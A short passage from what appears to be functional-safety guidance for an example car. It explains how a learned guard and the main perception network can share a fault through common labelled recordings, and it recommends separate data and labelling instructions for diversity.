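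If the guard is also learned, the causes of faults matter again. If the same firm labels the recordings for both networks and its instructions omit lorries standing across the road, both networks may fail to recognise one. They could share this development fault even if they had different structures and ran on separate processors. TR 5469 therefore recommends diversity in training data as well as in software. For the example car, the developer shall use separate recordings and labelling instructions for the guard.
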